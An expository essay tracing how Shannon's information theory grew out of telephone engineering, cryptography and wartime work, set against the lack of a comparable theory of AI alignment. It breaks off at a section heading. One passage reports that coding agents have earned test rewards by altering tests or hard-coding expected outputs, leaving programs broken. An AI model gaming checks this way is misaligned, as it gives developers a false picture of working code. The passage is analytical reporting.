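# Shannon's information theory and whether alignment theory can also come out of engineering problems

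## What was unsolved in telephone engineering, and what is unsolved in AI alignment?

Information theory is the mathematical study of how to measure information, how far a message can be compressed, and how fast it can be sent over an unreliable channel. Claude Shannon, an American mathematician and engineer, founded it with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which he wrote at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly. His colleagues there worked on noisy long-distance lines, crowded radio bands and, during the war, secret speech links. His theory applies to any channel, and it is foundational because it defines the basic quantities of its field and proves what is and is not possible in it.

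AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, has no theory comparable to Shannon's information theory. It does have plenty of concrete problems, many of them in frontier systems, the most capable AI systems of their time. Whether a theory of alignment could come out of those problems, as Shannon's came out of telephony, depends largely on what telephone engineers knew before 1948 and what they were missing.

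### What happens to a voice on a long line

A telephone turns the changing air pressure of a voice into a changing electric current, called the signal. Even a jagged signal is a sum of smooth waves of different frequencies, so a line that carries speech has to carry a range of frequencies. The width of that range, in hertz (cycles per second), is the line's bandwidth. In *From Intelligence to Information*, a chapter of their Shannon biography *A Mind at Play*, Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman put the range for a telephone conversation at roughly 200 to 3,200 hertz, a bandwidth of 3,000. Television would need 2,000 times that bandwidth.

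Bandwidth was worth money because any frequencies one call did not use were available for another. Engineers could shift several conversations to different frequencies, send them over the same pair of wires, and separate them with filters at the far end. *Carrier Systems on Long Distance Telephone Lines* (Affel, Demarest and Green, 1928) describes Bell equipment that added three telephone circuits to the ordinary one on a single pair.

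The current also weakens as it travels, which engineers call attenuation. *On Shannon and “Shannon’s formula”*, Lundheim's history of the ideas behind the theory, points out that for decades the only difficulty with distance was that the signal became too faint to work the receiver or to be heard. Vacuum-tube amplifiers changed that in the 1910s, and by 1915 a caller in New York could talk to San Francisco. The carrier systems of 1928 had a repeater, a station that amplifies the signal and sends it on, every 150 to 300 miles. A 3,000-mile route therefore had nine to nineteen repeaters.

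An amplifier, though, multiplies noise along with speech. Noise is the random disturbance that a signal picks up on its way, and the amplifier's own parts add more. Suppose that each stretch of line cuts power to a thousandth and each amplifier multiplies it by a thousand. The speech then reaches the last amplifier as strong as it reached the first. The noise from the first stretch also arrives undiminished, and every later stretch adds an equal amount. After twenty stretches, the speech is no louder, but the noise power is twenty times what it was after one. Turning up the amplifiers doesn't help, because it raises the speech and the noise together.

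### The theories of the 1920s

Telegraph engineers had run into limits on speed long before the 1920s. Operators on undersea cables had to send below their full speed, or the pulses ran together at the far end. By the 1920s telegraphy was a mature trade that improved in small steps, and Lundheim suggests that people naturally begin to ask at this stage how near they are to the limit.

Harry Nyquist, a physicist in the Bell System, gave a partial answer in *Certain Factors Affecting Telegraph Speed* (1924). His rule was

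W = K log m,

where W is the number of characters a telegraph can send in a given time, m is the number of different current strengths it uses, and K is a constant for a line that sends current pulses at a fixed rate. The reasoning is short. If each character consists of n pulses, and each pulse can take any of m strengths, there are mⁿ possible characters. Two telegraphs do the same job when they offer the same number of characters, that is, when n log m is the same for both. So a telegraph with more current strengths needs fewer pulses per character, and its speed goes up as log m. Going from two strengths to four doubles the speed. To double it again takes sixteen.

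Nyquist knew why engineers couldn't simply use a thousand current strengths. Interference adds to the current or subtracts from it, so neighbouring strengths have to be far enough apart for the receiver to tell them apart, and the available power limits the strongest. This is nearly a theory of noise, but he left it as a remark. In his formula, the engineer still has to supply m, the number of strengths.

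Ralph Hartley, also of the Bell System, wanted a single measure for telegraphs, telephones, pictures and television. In *Transmission of Information* (1928), he began by excluding meaning. He described a telegraph key operated by a ball that rolls at random into one of three pockets. Whether the result is a message or gibberish, the line must let the receiver tell which symbol was sent. The measure therefore depends on how many sequences the sender could have chosen, which is sⁿ for n choices from s symbols.

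As a measure, sⁿ is awkward, because it explodes as the message gets longer, while a telegraph finds the tenth word no harder to send than the first. Hartley wanted a quantity that grows in step with n and that comes out equal for any two systems offering equal numbers of sequences. Only a logarithm does this, and it gives

H = n log s.

Plus Magazine's *Information* compares two messages that hold the same amount of information. Four symbols from a two-letter alphabet make 2⁴ = 16 possible strings, and two symbols from a four-letter alphabet make 4² = 16. With logarithms to base 2, each message holds 4 bits, a unit that Shannon's paper later brought into print. Hartley's own example was the Baudot printing telegraph, which uses five two-valued pulses for each character. That allows 32 different characters at 5 bits each, so a message of 100 characters holds 500 bits.

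From this, Hartley argued that the most information a system can carry is proportional to its bandwidth multiplied by the time it is in use. This was useful for ruling out bad inventions, because a proposed system cannot work if its messages require more total bandwidth-times-time than its lines provide.

But Hartley reached this result by leaving out outside interference, on the ground that it only lowers performance somewhat further below the ideal. He focused on the blurring of one pulse into the next, which Lundheim judges a plain mistake, since a suitable circuit can in principle undo such blurring. Nyquist showed this in 1928. H also leaves out how likely each symbol is, so a Q counts as much as an E. In *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973), John Pierce, a Bell Labs colleague of Shannon's, thought that Hartley's definition seemed very modern but had not cleared up many hard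 cases. Both he and Shannon considered Nyquist's work more fruitful.

The physics of noise, meanwhile, was in good order. J. B. Johnson had studied the faint electrical noise of conductors, and Nyquist extended that work with a mathematical explanation, as Electronic Design's *Harry Nyquist* recounts. The electrons in anything warmer than absolute zero jostle about, and their jostling is a small random current. The noise power that a conductor can pass on is

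N = kTB,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and B the bandwidth. At room temperature, over a telephone's 3,000 hertz, this is about 10⁻¹⁷ watts, which is tiny until a chain of amplifiers has been at work on it. No improvement in workmanship removes it. And because B stands in the formula, a wider band lets in more noise.

By 1928 a single engineer had published both a law of signalling speed and a law of noise, but nobody combined the two for twenty years. Lundheim suggests this was partly because the mathematics of random processes was young and few engineers had learned it. That can't be the whole explanation, because some of those who combined the laws in the late 1940s used nothing that was unavailable in the 1920s. His more persuasive reason is that noise had only recently become a problem. Before there were good amplifiers, a weak signal faded out before noise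 mattered. Engineers who did think about noise grouped it with the other imperfections of real equipment, which they left out when looking for a general law.

### Digits that shed their noise

Practical inventions raised questions that theory could not yet answer. Edwin Armstrong showed in 1936 that frequency modulation (varying the frequency of the radio wave instead of its strength) could greatly reduce noise in a radio signal, provided that the signal took up a much wider band. Theorists had dismissed this possibility. Nobody could say how much noise reduction a given increase in bandwidth would provide.

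In 1937 Alec Reeves devised pulse-code modulation, which turns speech into digits. The transmitter measures the speech current at regular intervals, rounds each measurement to the nearest of a fixed set of levels, and sends the number of that level as a group of on-or-off pulses. With 128 levels, each measurement takes seven pulses (2⁷ = 128), so 8,000 measurements a second take 56,000 pulses a second. A line can carry at most two independent pulses a second for each hertz of bandwidth, so one conversation needs at least 28,000 hertz, about nine times the bandwidth of the original speech signal.

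The extra bandwidth makes a different sort of repeater possible. An amplifier has to pass on every small variation in an ordinary speech current, because any variation might be speech. A pulse can only be on or off, so the repeater can detect which it was and send out a clean new one. W. R. Bennett's *Statistics of Regenerative Digital Transmission* (1958) defines the ideal device as a staircase, which moves any incoming value to the nearest permitted level, combined with a clock, which limits sampling of the line to evenly spaced instants. The repeater removes any noise too small to push a pulse over the edge of its step.

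Sending a fresh pulse from each station produces far fewer errors than amplifying the old one. Suppose each pulse is +5 or −5 units and each stretch of line adds random noise with a typical size of 1 unit. If twenty plain amplifiers relay the pulses and only the final receiver decides what they were, the noise grows to about 4.5 units and the receiver gets roughly 13 pulses in every 100 wrong. If each station decides what the pulse was and sends a fresh one, it gets about three in ten million wrong, and the chain of twenty gets about six in a million wrong. Rounding at the start distorts the speech somewhat, but it happens only once, and finer levels reduce the distortion.

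Bell Labs took up pulse-code modulation with enthusiasm. Pierce recalls a military radio system that used it and was publicly demonstrated in October 1945. *Telephony by Pulse Code Modulation* (1947), by W. M. Goodall, reported an experiment in sending speech, and the January 1948 issue of *The Bell System Technical Journal* opened with a paper by Meacham and Peterson on a multichannel system good enough for long-distance calls. Pierce and some of his colleagues believed that the future had arrived, but he cheerfully admits that they were wrong. The attempt to use pulse-code modulation in the first long-haul microwave network failed.

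### What nobody could answer

By then engineers could compare competing schemes with each other, but they could not tell how good any scheme could possibly be. Pierce notes that the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels rose in proportion to the bandwidth in pulse-code modulation, but only with the logarithm of the bandwidth in Armstrong's system. This comparison did not show whether a still better scheme was possible. Hartley's formula could not help, because it requires the number of levels the receiver can distinguish, and that number depends on the noise. Without noise, the sender could use levels as fine as he liked and send any amount of information through the narrowest band. The unsolved problem was how much information a line can carry with a given bandwidth, signal power and amount of noise.

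Errors were also a problem. The obvious remedy is repetition. If a line gets one digit in ten wrong, the sender can transmit each digit three times and the receiver can take the majority, which cuts the errors to 2.8 in 100 and the speed to a third. Five copies cut the errors to a little under 1 in 100, and getting below one in a million takes 23. With repetition, the error rate approaches zero only as the speed does too, and nothing in Nyquist's or Hartley's papers suggested an alternative. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* builds on those papers, and its introduction lists the effect of noise first among its additions. Shannon answered both problems with a single number, the channel capacity.

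### The position in alignment

AI developers also have schemes that help but no theory of how much any scheme could help. Most of these schemes rely on oversight, in which people or other AI systems judge and correct a system's behaviour. People cannot read everything a frontier system writes, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, that learns from human judgements to score the first one's outputs. Typically, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices, the reward model can score answers that nobody has looked at, and the developer trains the main system to produce answers that score well. The score is a proxy for the judges' preferences, which are themselves a proxy for what users want.

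A score can fail to measure what developers intend even when it doesn't depend on human taste. For example, developers commonly reward coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, when a program passes a set of automatic tests. An agent can earn that reward by repairing the program, but also by altering the test or writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. Frontier agents have used both of these workarounds, which give a perfect score but leave the program broken. If training optimises a flawed score hard enough, quality can fall while the score rises, which is known as over-optimisation.

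How worrying this is depends partly on agency, the property of choosing actions because they bring about certain outcomes. Hardly anyone would say that a thermostat chooses to warm a room, but a coding agent that plans for hours and changes course when something fails is a much harder case. Suppose the agent has tampered with a test. Correcting this behavior may be enough if it was a habit that training happened to reinforce, but an agent that tampered in order to score well may find another way to do so. Researchers have no agreed definition of agency that would let them examine a trained system and determine which explanation is right.

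Alignment researchers also lack a measure for supervision comparable to Shannon's entropy, H. They don't know how much of what people want a limited number of fallible judgements can convey to a system. Nor do they know whether overseers can make serious mistakes rare without checking every action so many times that the system no longer saves anyone work. Nyquist and Hartley had at least identified a quantity to take the logarithm of, while alignment researchers still dispute which quantities a theory should be about.

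## Did engineering problems or curiosity lead Shannon to his theory?

Nobody at Bell Labs asked Shannon for a theory of communication. He took the problem from Hartley's paper, which he had read as a student, and worked on it for about nine years, often at night and at home. But during those years he also worked on practical jobs, several of them secret, that involved noise, codes and probability. People who have studied his papers disagree about how much he owed to those jobs, and his own recollections aren't entirely consistent.

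### Relays, genes and a letter to Vannevar Bush

Shannon came to MIT in 1936, with degrees in mathematics and electrical engineering, to help run a mechanical computer called the differential analyzer. More than a hundred relays, switches that an electric current opens or closes, controlled part of the machine (Guizzo, *The Essential Message*, 2003). Telephone engineers used thousands of relays to route calls, and designing the circuits was slow and tedious. According to Golomb, Berlekamp and colleagues, in *Claude Elwood Shannon*, Shannon spent the summer of 1937 at Bell Labs and then wrote the master's thesis that made such circuits much easier to design.

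The thesis applied an algebra that George Boole had invented in the nineteenth century for statements that are either true or false. Two switches in a row pass current only if the first and the second are closed, while two switches side by side pass it if the first or the second is closed. A circuit can therefore be written as a formula made of "and" and "or", and simplifying the formula simplifies the circuit. For example, a circuit that should conduct when A and B are closed, or when A and C are closed, needs four contacts if built as described. The equivalent formula "A and (B or C)" needs only three. The thesis ends with five of Shannon's own designs, including a combination lock, a vote counter and an adder for binary numbers, according to the encyclopedia entry *Shannon, Claude Elwood*.

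Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of the computer, then suggested that Shannon do the same for genetics. In *A Mind at Play*, Soni and Goodman (2017) describe the resulting doctoral dissertation, which included an equation for the frequencies of three variants of a gene after any number of generations. To make real predictions with it, geneticists needed data that nobody had. Bush warned Shannon that few of them would take up an outsider's method, and Shannon never published the dissertation. By the summer of 1940, however, Bell engineers were designing circuits with his relay algebra, and Shannon wrote to Bush that he got quite a kick out of this. The comparison is imperfect because only the relay work had been published. Still, Shannon used much the same approach in both fields, and it caught on where people were already struggling with the problem it solved.

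In February 1939, when he was supposed to be working on genetics, Shannon wrote to Bush that he had been analysing, off and on, "some of the fundamental properties of general systems for the transmission of intelligence". Engineers used "intelligence" to mean whatever their signals carried, and Shannon's examples ranged from telegraphy to television. He thought practically all such systems could be put into one general form. He mentioned Hartley, included a series of equations, and remarked that several theorems at the foundation of communication engineering had not been thoroughly investigated.

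The letter is the best evidence that curiosity came first, because Shannon had no communications job when he wrote it. But he had already spent a summer at Bell Labs, and he was drawing on a telephone engineer's paper to ask about the systems that telephone engineers worked on.

Shannon went back for the summer of 1940, and one of his tasks was to work out how many colours were needed for the wires in cables joining relays and other devices. Wires that come out of a cable at the same point must have different colours so that people can tell them apart. He proved that if at most m wires meet at any point, the most colours any network can need is one and a half times m, rounded down. For example, if three devices have two wires between each pair, four wires meet at each device. Any two of the six wires share an end, so the network needs all six colours that the formula allows. Engineers could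 use this small result at once, and it set a limit for every possible network.

That autumn he began a fellowship at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, under the mathematician Hermann Weyl. He told Weyl that he wanted to work on measuring information. Soni and Goodman say that he won Weyl over by comparing messages to particles in physics, since both follow paths that are random but obey laws of probability. In an interview that Price (1984) published, Shannon dated his first probabilistic model of information to this year. He had started with the simplest source he could think of, a tossed coin, and asked whether the results are easier to send if the coin is loaded. They are easier to send, because if the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the sender can save time by reporting only how many heads came up before each tail. Hartley's measure doesn't depend on these odds, so it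 doesn't reflect the saving.

In a note for Price's article, Shannon dated his results on coding for noiseless channels to 1940 and 1941, when he was at Princeton. If that's right, he had much of the theory of compression before his war work began. But he was relying on his memory of four decades earlier. A biography of Alan Turing gives a manuscript date of 1940, which would be firmer evidence, but Shannon said that date was a misprint.

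### Guns, scrambled speech and secret codes

Shannon joined Bell Labs in 1941, partly because he didn't want to go to war and thought he could contribute more there. His first big subject was anti-aircraft fire. A gunner has to aim at where the plane will be when the shell arrives, and the instruments that track the plane make random errors. Suppose they measure its position once a second, with a typical error of 10 metres. Predicting its position 20 seconds ahead by extending a line through the last two measurements gives a typical error of about 290 metres. Averaging over more measurements reduces this error, but the prediction then takes longer to adjust if the pilot turns.

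Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, treated the plane's path and the tracking errors as random processes and worked out the best way to separate them. Readers called his report the Yellow Peril because of its yellow cover and difficult mathematics. Shannon read it with interest. He worked in Hendrik Bode's group, where people thought Wiener's solution was perfect on paper but hard to use, because it assumed an endless signal and real tracking lasts a few seconds. In a classified report of 1946, Ralph Blackman, Bode and Shannon offered a more practical method. They pointed to "an obvious analogy" between smoothing the tracking data and separating a signal from noise in a communication system, and they used filters developed for the telephone network. By then Bell Labs had already sent its gun directors to the war without this method. In *A Simplified Derivation of Linear Least Square Smoothing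 and Prediction Theory* (1950), Bode and Shannon derived Wiener's main results from the theory of electric circuits.

This work gave Shannon practice in treating the signal, as well as the noise, as random, and he acknowledged Wiener's influence in the 1948 paper. It can't have given him much more. The 1946 report applied ideas from telephone engineering to gunnery, not the reverse. Shannon's main theorem is about how well a sender can choose signals to suit the receiver. Gunnery has no equivalent of such a code, because an enemy pilot doesn't choose his path to make the gunner's task easier.

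The X System, or SIGSALY, was much closer to Shannon's subject. This speech scrambler carried secret conversations between Washington and London. Bell engineers had tried many ways of scrambling the ordinary speech current, but somebody always broke them, and sometimes a listener could follow a scrambled conversation by ear. The engineers knew that telegraph messages were safe if the sender combined them with a random key that only the receiver shared. To encrypt speech this way, they had to turn it into numbers.

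The vocoder, which Homer Dudley had invented at Bell Labs before the war, first reduced the voice to a few slowly changing currents. The equipment then measured and rounded each current (sampling and quantising), as in pulse-code modulation. Finally it added a random number from the key to each rounded value. Suppose there are six levels, numbered 0 to 5, and the count goes back to 0 after 5. If the speech value is 4 and the key is 5, the sum is 9, which is sent as 3. The receiver subtracts the same 5 and recovers the 4. An eavesdropper who picks up the 3 learns nothing about the speech value, because each of the six possible values would give 3 with some key, and all the keys are equally likely.

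*The Unspeakable System*, another chapter of Soni and Goodman's biography, describes the machine as some forty racks of equipment that weighed about fifty-five tons and drew 30,000 watts. The engineers joked that they got a milliwatt of poor-quality speech from it. Shannon, one of almost thirty people on the project, checked that the encryption was sound, but nobody told him what his calculations were for.

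One blog post, *Bell Labs' Unsung Heros in the History of Computing*, gives most of the credit to SIGSALY's builders. According to the post, they had the essential ideas first, and Shannon later wrote down what was common knowledge among them. This may well be true of sampling, quantising and random keys, which the machine used years before his papers appeared. But its builders didn't need the results that surprised people in 1948: a formula for the maximum rate at which a noisy channel can carry information, and a proof that a sender can make errors as rare as he likes below that rate.

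Shannon wrote up his study of secrecy in a classified report, *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* (1945), dated the day before Japan signed its surrender. In a footnote, he said he intended to develop some of the results in a separate memorandum on the transmission of information. Near the end of the report he used the phrase "information theory", possibly the first time anyone had.

### Which came first?

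The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie (2015), in *Preface to Claude Shannon’s A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, argues that the order of publication has misled people. Shannon published his theory of communication in 1948 and his paper on secrecy in 1949, so the secrecy paper looks like an application of the theory. But Shannon's 1945 report on cryptography already contains much of the 1948 paper. Diffie reads the report's early pages as developing information theory in support of cryptography, and he thinks the report shows what motivated the theory.

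Shannon told Price almost the opposite. He said he had started with communication and used cryptography as "a way of legitimatizing the work". A general theory of communication was not a priority during the war, but a report on secrecy was. He also wasn't ready to write up the communication theory, whereas he could write up anything on cryptography in any shape. He later copied parts of the secrecy report word for word into the 1948 paper.

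The overlap that Diffie found is consistent with both explanations, since in a report for cryptographers Shannon would naturally introduce his ideas as tools for cryptography, wherever they came from. The 1939 letter is evidence against Diffie's view because it predates all the secrecy work, but it shows only that Shannon had the question by then, not when he found the answers. His own dates vary. He told Price that he had spent at least two or three years on communication before he turned to secrecy in about 1943 or 1944. In another interview, he said that his ideas were most developed between 1943 and 1945, which were also the years of the scrambler and the secrecy report.

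Shannon sometimes defended a particular order of events, but at other times he said that cryptography and information theory had grown together. He told David Kahn, a historian of cryptography, that they "were so close together you couldn’t separate them", according to Papers We Love, an online collection of computing papers. He also acknowledged that working on codes had led him back to the good parts of information theory. Price asked him whether he would have had the fan diagrams in the 1948 paper without cryptography. In these diagrams, lines spread from each signal a sender might transmit to the several signals a receiver might get. According to Guizzo, Shannon answered that he had no idea. That is probably his most reliable statement on the question, since he was recalling work from forty years earlier.

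*How Information Got Re-Invented* (Nautilus, 2017), an extract from Soni and Goodman's biography of Shannon, takes a position between the two. The biographers don't think cryptography drove his breakthrough. They trace both his cryptography and his information theory to an interest in the statistical patterns of messages, which a codebreaker exploits and a telegraph company can remove.

"I am very seldom interested in applications," Shannon told Price. He preferred to ask whether a problem was elegant. In one paper he had worked out what kind of noise harms a transmitter most and how best to transmit against it. Price suspected a military purpose, since an army needs to know this about jamming. Shannon replied that Price was imputing "a little more practical purpose to my thinking than actually exists". Yet he told *IEEE Spectrum* in 1992 that he had started from a specific problem, how best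 to improve transmission over a noisy telegraph or telephone channel, and generalised from there. These answers are compatible, because a person can find a practical problem fascinating without caring much whether anyone uses the solution.

A researcher led by curiosity needs an employer who allows it. The mathematics group at Bell Labs advised the engineers on their problems and otherwise chose its own projects. Shannon said that nobody there ever told him what to work on. Soni and Goodman quote Jon Gertner's history of the Labs, *The Idea Factory*, on the physicist Clinton Davisson, who followed his own interests with little apparent concern for whether they helped the telephone company. During the war, though, Shannon had to do a lot of assigned work. Maria Moulton, a neighbour he was dating, thought this made him sick because he wanted to pursue his own work. She remembered him going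 silent for two or three days at a time and covering napkins with equations.

Shannon was still working on the theory in 1947, when he asked Brockway McMillan, the mathematician in the next office, to help him prove a theorem about reliable communication. Shannon drew a column of points on the left, another on the right, and lines fanning out from one to the other. McMillan couldn't tell exactly what he was supposed to prove.

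### The others who came close

Several engineers were meanwhile finding part of the answer by a much shorter route. Rioul and Magossi (2014), in *On Shannon’s Formula and Hartley’s Rule*, reconstruct it. Suppose a transmitter can send any voltage between −A and A, and noise shifts it by at most Δ. Voltages 2Δ apart can never be confused, so the number of usable levels is 1 + A/Δ, and each sample of the signal carries

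log₂(1 + A/Δ) bits.

With a range of −7 to 7 volts and noise of at most 1 volt, there are eight levels, at −7, −5 and so on up to 7, and each sample carries 3 bits. Compare Shannon's formula, in which P is the average power of the signal and N that of the noise:

½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits.

The French engineer Jacques Laplume published a version of the levels argument in April 1948, three months before the first part of Shannon's paper. Stanford Goldman published one in May and C. W. Earp in June, though Earp claimed to have written his in October 1946. William Tuller defended an MIT thesis containing the argument in June. He had heard in 1946 that Shannon was working on something similar, but he didn't learn the details until he had finished his own work. André Clavier published his version in December. He and Shannon had spoken at the same New York meeting in November 1947, but neither mentioned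 the other in print.

So many people reached the formula at once because pulse-code modulation had taught engineers to think of speech as a series of levels. Anyone who then asked how many levels the noise allows, and took the logarithm as Hartley had done, arrived at the formula. Theorists also wanted a better way to judge communication systems. Robert Fano, an MIT engineer, wrote that Wiener's filtering theory had led people to see the need for a general one, because Wiener had chosen his measure of error mainly for mathematical convenience.

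The weakness of the levels argument is its assumption about noise. Rioul and Magossi show that the argument is exact if the noise is spread evenly between −Δ and Δ, but the thermal noise in a wire has no fixed maximum. Tuller spaced his levels one typical noise amplitude apart and assumed that a receiver would recognise a change of that size at once. With thermal noise, a receiver that picks the nearest level would get about six samples in ten wrong. Spacing the levels six times as far apart would reduce that to about 3 in 1,000 but lower the rate, and no spacing would eliminate errors. Tuller had only estimated the rate for this kind of channel and could not show that it was achievable.

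Wiener came closest to Shannon's theory. He worked with probabilities for both signal and noise, and got Shannon's formula exactly by taking the uncertainty about a signal before someone sees the noisy version and subtracting the uncertainty that remains afterward. But he didn't start from a definite communication problem, with a message to send and a receiver who has to recover it. He had no codes, so he couldn't say what a sender would have to do to reach the limit. Pierce heard from people he considered competent that Wiener never learned what Shannon had done because he believed he already knew.

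Shannon alone proved the coding theorem, which says that a sender can make errors as rare as he likes, at any rate below the capacity, by coding long stretches of a message together. Historians who argue over whether information theory was due in 1948 often have different results in mind. Lundheim called Shannon's formula a concept whose time had come, and it is hard to disagree, since so many independent versions appeared within a year. Robert McEliece, who wrote a standard textbook, said that the times were not ripe for the theory as a whole, and he was surely right about the coding theorem. Nobody else is known to have been close to it. Fano, who knew the field as well as anyone, couldn't think of anyone who might have guessed that such a theory existed.

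Work on an engineering problem that was ready to be solved produced a good formula several times, and would have done so without Shannon. But the theorem that gave the formula its meaning required someone to keep thinking about the problem after he had an answer that would have satisfied most engineers.

### How Shannon said he worked

On 20 March 1952, Shannon gave a talk called "Creative Thinking" in an internal lecture series at Bell Labs, the nearest he came to explaining his methods. He advised his colleagues to begin by simplifying a problem, even until it hardly resembled the original, and to put the complications back after solving the simple version. They could also look for a similar problem that somebody had already solved, restate the question in different words, or break a big jump into smaller ones. If they were stuck, they could assume the conclusion and work back to the start.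 He also told them to try to generalise any result they found.

Shannon's example of working a problem backwards was a machine to play nim, a game in which players take objects from piles. A circuit that calculated the right move directly from the position was complicated. He found a simpler one that started from possible results and used feedback to run through them until one matched the position on the board.

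These steps are easy to find in the 1948 paper. Shannon simplified the problem by leaving out meaning, as Hartley had, and by starting with noiseless telegraphy. He split communication into a source, a transmitter, a channel, a receiver and a destination, so that he could study compressing a message separately from protecting it. His measure of information had the same form as an existing formula in the physics of heat, a likeness he had pointed out in 1945. Engineers had asked how to keep noise away from a signal, and he restated the problem as which signals a receiver can still tell apart after noise has altered them. He generalised Hartley's measure from equally likely symbols to symbols with any probabilities. In his boldest step, an inversion, he proved that good codes exist by showing that codes picked at random are good on average, without constructing one.

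Shannon gave the talk four years after the paper, and his advice was broad enough to fit many discoveries. He had also simplified and generalised in his work on genetics, to little effect. One condition for simplifying a problem is being able to restore the complications later, which he could take for granted in 1948. He could leave noise out of the first part of the paper and restore it in the second because Johnson and Nyquist had measured it and written down its law twenty years before.

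## What does Shannon's theory of communication say?

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon added probability and noise, which Hartley had left out. He dealt first with probability, on a line that never makes an error, and then with noise. He defined the entropy of a source of messages and the capacity of a line, and proved that these two numbers determine how fast a sender can get messages across.

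### A message is a choice from a set

Shannon's paper opens with a diagram of a communication system with five parts. An information source produces a message. A transmitter turns the message into a signal, a channel carries the signal while noise disturbs it, and a receiver is designed to rebuild the message for its destination, which may be a person or a machine. The transmitter can be as simple as a telephone or as elaborate as pulse-code modulation equipment.

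Shannon then wrote that messages often mean something, but that this is "irrelevant to the engineering problem", because an engineer builds a system before anyone knows which message it will carry, so it has to work for every message the source might select. The design depends on the set of possible messages and how likely each one is.

The telegraph companies of the time sold standard greetings for birthdays and anniversaries, and their clerks sent a short number instead of the full text. If a company offers 64 greetings, six binary digits are enough to identify one (2⁶ = 64), however long or heartfelt it is. A meaningful message and a nonsensical one can therefore contain the same amount of information, as the mathematician Warren Weaver explained in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*. He added that engineers can ignore meaning, but that their work might still be relevant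 to questions about it.

### Entropy and the shortest code

Six digits per greeting is the right answer if customers choose all 64 equally often. If half of them choose the same one, the company can do better by giving that greeting a very short number. Shannon's measure takes this into account. Learning that something of probability p has happened provides log₂(1/p) bits, so a likely event provides little and a rare one a lot. The entropy H of a source is the average of this quantity over everything the source might produce:

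H = Σ p log₂(1/p).

Shannon's example is a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, each independently of the last. An A provides 1 bit, a B provides 2, and a C or a D provides 3. The average is

H = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter.

Hartley's measure gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which is correct only if the four letters are equally likely. Entropy is highest in that case and zero when the outcome is certain.

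Another way to get 1.75 is to count questions. Someone trying to find out the letter can ask "Is it A?", and the chances of yes and no are equal. Half the time the answer is no, and "Is it B?" is again an even bet. A quarter of the time a third question is needed to separate C from D. The average number of questions is 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75. Writing 0 for each yes and 1 for each no, and treating the last question as "Is it C?", gives a code:

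| Letter | Probability | Code | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

With this code the message BADAACAB becomes 10011100110010, which is 14 digits for 8 letters, or 1.75 per letter. The receiver needs no gaps between letters, because no letter's code is the beginning of another's.

Shannon placed three requirements on any measure of uncertainty. It must change smoothly with the probabilities, and for equally likely outcomes it must increase with their number. If a choice is split into smaller choices made in sequence, the total uncertainty must equal the uncertainty of the first choice plus the average uncertainty of those that follow. He proved that only H meets all three requirements, apart from the choice of unit. Shannon called this proof "in no way necessary" for the theory, though readers often take it for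 the foundation. He thought the real justification for H was what he could prove with it.

The main result for a line without errors is the source coding theorem. If a source has an entropy of H bits per symbol and a line can carry C bits per second, codes exist that send symbols at rates as close as one likes to C/H per second, but no code can exceed that rate. On a line that carries 1,000 bits per second, the code above sends about 571 letters per second, while a code that uses two binary digits for every letter sends only 500.

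For an error-free line, Shannon defined C by counting the different signals the line could carry in a given time, taking the logarithm, and dividing by the time. A teletype with 32 equally long symbols carries 5 bits per symbol. Morse code symbols differ in length. If the shortest pulse lasts one unit of time, a dot takes two units, a dash four, a space between letters three, and a space between words six. One space may not directly follow another. Shannon counted the allowed sequences according to how they end and found that a telegraph line using these symbols carries at most 0.539 bits per unit of time.

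The four-letter source is unusually convenient, because its probabilities are all halves of halves. Consider instead a loaded coin that lands tails one time in ten. Its entropy is

0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.9 × log₂(10/9) = 0.469 bits per toss,

yet a code that handles one toss at a time can't use less than one digit. The sender has to encode many tosses together.

Ten thousand tosses of this coin will give about 1,000 tails, and almost always between 910 and 1,090. Any particular sequence with exactly 1,000 tails has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁶⁹⁰, so there must be roughly 2⁴⁶⁹⁰ typical sequences, a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ that could occur. If the sender and receiver number the typical sequences in advance, the sender can send a sequence's number, which takes a little under half as many binary digits as there were tosses. The remaining sequences get longer codes, but they turn up too rarely to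 affect the average length much. Shannon showed that the same thing happens with any source of the kind he considered. When N is large, one can for most purposes treat the source's sequences of N symbols as though there were just 2^(HN) of them, all equally likely.

He also gave a method that doesn't divide sequences into likely and unlikely ones. Each block of N symbols gets a code of log₂(1/p) digits, rounded up, where p is the probability of the block. Rounding up adds less than one digit per block, or less than 1/N of a digit per symbol. For the loaded coin, blocks of 10 tosses need fewer than 0.57 digits per toss on average, and blocks of 100 need fewer than 0.48. The method adds delay, because the sender has to wait for the whole block before choosing its code.

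The symbols in a real message depend on one another. In English, for example, H often follows T and hardly ever follows X. Shannon treated a writer as a random process that chooses each letter with probabilities that depend on the letters before it, and he made samples to show how quickly the output comes to resemble English. To imitate pairs of letters, he opened a book at random and copied down a letter. He then turned to another page, read until he found the same letter, and copied the one after it. Doing this with words produced the phrase "attack on an English writer that the character of this".

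Shannon estimated that English is about 50% redundant, counting patterns up to about eight letters long. This means that the structure of the language determines half of what people write. One of his tests was to delete letters from a passage and ask somebody to restore them. If a reader can restore a passage with half its letters deleted, the redundancy must be at least 50%. At that level, an ideal code could halve the time a telegram takes on an error-free line. Shannon also related redundancy to crosswords. If the language's restrictions on letters are assumed to be fairly random, large puzzles are just possible at 50% redundancy, and three-dimensional ones should be possible at 33%.

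Entropy depends on what the engineer knows about the source and chooses to use. A machine that calculates the digits of π has zero entropy, even though the digits look random, because the receiver can build a second machine and get the same digits without a line. If building a second machine is too much trouble, the engineer can treat the digits as random and provide a line that could carry any sequence of digits.

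### How much gets through the noise

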